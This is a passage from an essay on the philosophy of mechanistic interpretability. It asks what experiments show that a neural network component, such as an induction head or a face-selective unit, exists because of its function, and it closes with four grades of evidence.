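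The experiment suggests that a network develops a separate face system because it has to recognise faces. However, some face-related features don't need training in face recognition. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, showed pictures of faces and of 15 other kinds of thing to an untrained version of AlexNet with randomly permuted weights. Some units in its last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a fuller study, describes earlier work in which random networks could do other visual tasks, including one that could reconstruct corrupted images without any training.

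The two findings are compatible, because responding more to faces than to chairs is different from telling one face from another. Together they show that experimenters must specify which property depends on the task and must include an untrained network as a control. If a unit's preference for faces exists before training, the task doesn't explain that preference, though it may explain why later layers came to use the unit.

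A researcher may also be correct to call the same model specialised or unspecialised, depending on which directions in its representations she examines. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes a model that learned to identify faces, bodies and objects together. The three kinds of image occupied separate regions in the three directions along which the model's representations varied most, but the tasks shared features in the remaining directions.

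A feature that appears only under a certain task may still be a by-product, like our trouble with upside-down faces. People also often see faces in clouds and electrical sockets. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, proposed that this results from optimising vision for both faces and objects, and tested the idea by training networks on different combinations of the two. If they are right, seeing these faces is a by-product of optimising for both.

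Changing the task also tends to change both the training data and the loss. A network that learns to recognise faces sees more pictures of faces than a network trained on another task, and its loss depends on telling them apart. To separate their effects, a researcher could train two networks on the same photographs and change only which answers count as correct in the loss.

### A shortcut for one-layer models

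Olsson and colleagues changed how easily the network could form induction heads, rather than changing the task. An induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to supply information about the preceding token, so a model with only one attention layer can't form induction heads. Models with two layers can, and they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text at about the time their induction heads appear.

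Olsson and colleagues gave each head a way round the obstacle. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. They let each head mix the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

new key at *j* = *a* · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *a*) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts for each head. With *a* near 0, a head can find the position that follows an earlier copy of the current token without help from another layer. If induction heads produce the improvement, one-layer models should now improve too and deeper models should improve sooner, and both of these happened.

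This is better evidence than the original coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the cause and predicted what would happen. It supports the claim that induction heads help models use earlier text, but it is weaker evidence about why the heads form. The change made induction easier to learn without changing its benefit, so it shows that the missing information had limited one-layer models. The experiment would have been more direct evidence about purpose if the researchers had made induction useless and found that the heads did not form.

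### Penalising a head for following grammar

Researchers can also stop a component from forming and see what the network fails to learn. Angelica Chen, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and others did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), using language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Some heads in such models attend along grammatical links, for example from a verb to its object. These heads appear abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, and the models then get better at grammar.

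To find out whether the heads matter for that later improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = *L* + *μA*

where *A* measures how much attention follows grammatical links and *μ* sets the strength of the term. A positive *μ* discourages this kind of attention and a negative one encourages it. Models that couldn't develop it didn't acquire normal grammatical abilities. Ablating the heads after training could not have shown this, because it would have come too late to affect what the model learned.

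But the penalty acts on the component itself, not on its benefit. Preventing a chick from growing wings would show that wings matter for flight, but not why birds have them. The penalty also has side effects. Each head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that can't attend to a verb's object has to attend to something else, and the new pattern may itself be harmful.

More surprisingly, when the researchers suppressed grammatical attention only briefly, near the start of training, the finished model was better than one that had developed normally. They concluded that this kind of attention competes with other useful traits. This poses little problem for a historical account of function, because gradient descent takes whichever small step lowers the loss now. A component can therefore form because it helps at that moment, even if the network would eventually have done better by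 forming it later. The result does count against assuming that any component training produces must be part of the best solution.

### Heads that change jobs

A component's early contribution may differ from its later one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads across 12 language models. A function-vector head's output carries information about what task the examples in a prompt illustrate. Given "hot, cold; big, small; fast", such a head would help convey that the task is to give opposites.

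When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, they found that the ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This is compatible with what Olsson and colleagues found in small models, because they instead measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt also looked at earlier stages of training and found that many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads.

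If we identify a head by its place in the network, the same head first continued repeated patterns and later carried information about the task. Selected-effects theorists disagree about which of these is its function. It is the first if function depends on what originally shaped a component, but if only recent history counts, as Griffiths proposed, it is the second, provided that carrying this information is what has kept the head's weights in place. Ablating the head in the finished model shows only its later role.

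Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Their observations fit this, but heads in certain layers might just be well placed to learn both mechanisms. Researchers could test this by preventing induction early in training, as the grammar experiment did with syntactic attention, and checking whether function-vector heads still form at the usual point in training.

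### An ability that fades

If a component exists because of its benefit, we might expect it to weaken once something else provides that benefit. Aaditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz and others studied a case of this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They gave networks a sequence of labeled images and then another image to label. A network can do this by finding a matching image in the sequence and copying its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It can also store the labels in its weights.

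Stephanie Chan and others had earlier found, in 2022, that in-context learning emerged when items of the same kind came in clusters in the training data, but not when they were spread evenly. Spreading them evenly nearly removes the benefit of looking back, because looking back is useful only if the relevant item has occurred recently. But the change affected the data as a whole, so it could have influenced the network in other ways.

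Singh and his colleagues studied why in-context learning sometimes disappears if training continues. They found that it is replaced by a hybrid strategy, in which the network recalls an image's label from its weights but relies on that label also appearing somewhere in the sequence. The task didn't change, and copying the label of the matching image would still have given the right answer. But once the hybrid strategy also produced the right answers, there was less error left for copying to reduce.

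This resembles the two-pathway model, in which the weaker pathway shrank after the stronger one had removed most of the error. But in the real networks, the two strategies shared some of their parts, and in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the hybrid strategy was slowly developing alongside it. The researchers call this process "coopetition" because the strategies helped each other as well as competing. A part that both strategies use may survive when one of them fades, so the loss of an ability doesn't imply that every part that supported it has lost its function.

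Weight decay complicates the case further. In 2023, Singh and others reported that penalising large weights can make in-context learning last longer, even though decay might be expected to remove a strategy that has become redundant. But decay also acts on the strategy that would replace in-context learning, and storing many labels may require larger weights than copying does. Whether decay removes a particular component therefore depends on the size of the weights that competing components require.

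### Taking away only the benefit

These experiments change the task, the architecture, the component or the data. A more direct test would hold these fixed and change only how much the component's effect lowers the loss.

We can work out what to expect in a small model. A pathway of strength *s* has to produce an output of 1, and engineers add a fixed helper that already supplies an amount *h*. With weight decay of strength *λ*, and the same kind of pathway as before, the strength changes at the rate

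d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(1 − *h* − *s* − *λ*)

If the pathway starts at a small positive strength, it settles at 1 − *h* − *λ*, or shrinks to nothing if that isn't positive. With *λ* at 0.01, the results are:

| Amount supplied by the helper | Final strength of the pathway |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 or more | 0 |

The pathway can do its job in every row, but its final strength depends on how much of that job is left to do. This graded result would be more convincing than a single comparison, because few other explanations predict the same curve.

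Removing the reward for what a part does is harder with an induction head. A researcher could exclude tokens that complete a repeated pattern from the loss, so that copying them correctly no longer reduces the loss. But she would also have to exclude tokens where copying gives the wrong answer, such as "Potter" after the third "Mrs". Otherwise training would penalize copying instead of just not rewarding it. In a long text, most tokens follow one that has occurred before, so excluding all of these would leave little to train on. She would probably need short passages or artificial sequences.

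To test whether induction heads form because they help predict certain tokens, a researcher could save a network just before the heads form and continue training two copies, one with the loss on those tokens and one without. Both copies would start with the same weights and see the same text. Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning experiments are unusually easy to replicate. Biologists, by contrast, can't rerun the evolution of the heart from the same ancestor. If the heads failed to form in the second copy, a third copy, trained without the loss on an equal number of unrelated tokens, would show whether this was just because there was less to learn from.

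The same design could separate a function from a side effect. Suppose a head copies text and also helps with translation. The researcher could train the model four times, rewarding both effects, only copying, only translation, or neither. If the head forms whenever copying is rewarded and never when only translation is, then it exists because of copying, and its help with translation is a side effect, like the sound of the heart. If either reward is enough, both effects can explain the head. If the head forms only when both are rewarded, neither effect explains it alone.

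To test persistence, an experimenter would remove the reward after the head had formed. In the small model, a pathway that has lost its reward shrinks if there is weight decay and otherwise keeps its strength indefinitely. So if a component outlasts its benefit in a network trained without weight decay, that is not evidence that the benefit was irrelevant to how the component arose.

### Four grades of evidence

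Evidence that a component has a purpose can be graded by how much it explains about why the component is there. The grades don't form a strict order, because a component may have formed by accident but now persist because of its benefit, or may have formed because of a benefit it has since lost.

1. The component contributes now. Ablation and patching can establish this if researchers allow for self-repair and use controls like those in Yavuz's experiments. It is enough for Cummins's causal-role function. If the contribution is to something people want from the system, it is also enough for a deployment function, and if it helps to solve the problem that the engineers set for the whole system, it is enough for Kitcher's design-problem account. The edge detector with frozen random weights reaches this grade.

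2. The component appears only under the task. The separate face systems that Dobs and colleagues found are the best example here, provided that the claim concerns the separation and not mere selectivity for faces. Evidence of this kind supports the view of Cao and Yamins that a task can explain a feature of a network. Together with a present contribution, it makes a stronger case that the component is part of a solution to the task than ablation does alone. It doesn't satisfy a historical account of function, since by-products can also depend on the task. The frozen edge detector fails this test, because it would have been there whatever the task was.

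3. The component fails to form when its benefit is removed. The experiments on clustered data come closest to this, but they concern an ability and not a single component. A clean result would satisfy the first part of Wright's formula, that the component is there because of what it does, and an ablation could establish the second. It would also support a historical account like Butlin's, though it would leave open the problem about the first change to weights that start at exactly zero.

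4. The component persists only while its benefit lasts. This is the kind of stabilising effect that Shea's account needs, and it also fits Griffiths's emphasis on recent history. The fading of in-context learning is suggestive evidence, although the strategies involved share parts. For Garson, researchers would also have to show that the component outlasted its competitors because of what it did, as the stronger pathway does in the two-pathway model. Millikan, who requires reproduction, could accept such evidence only for copies of a trained network.
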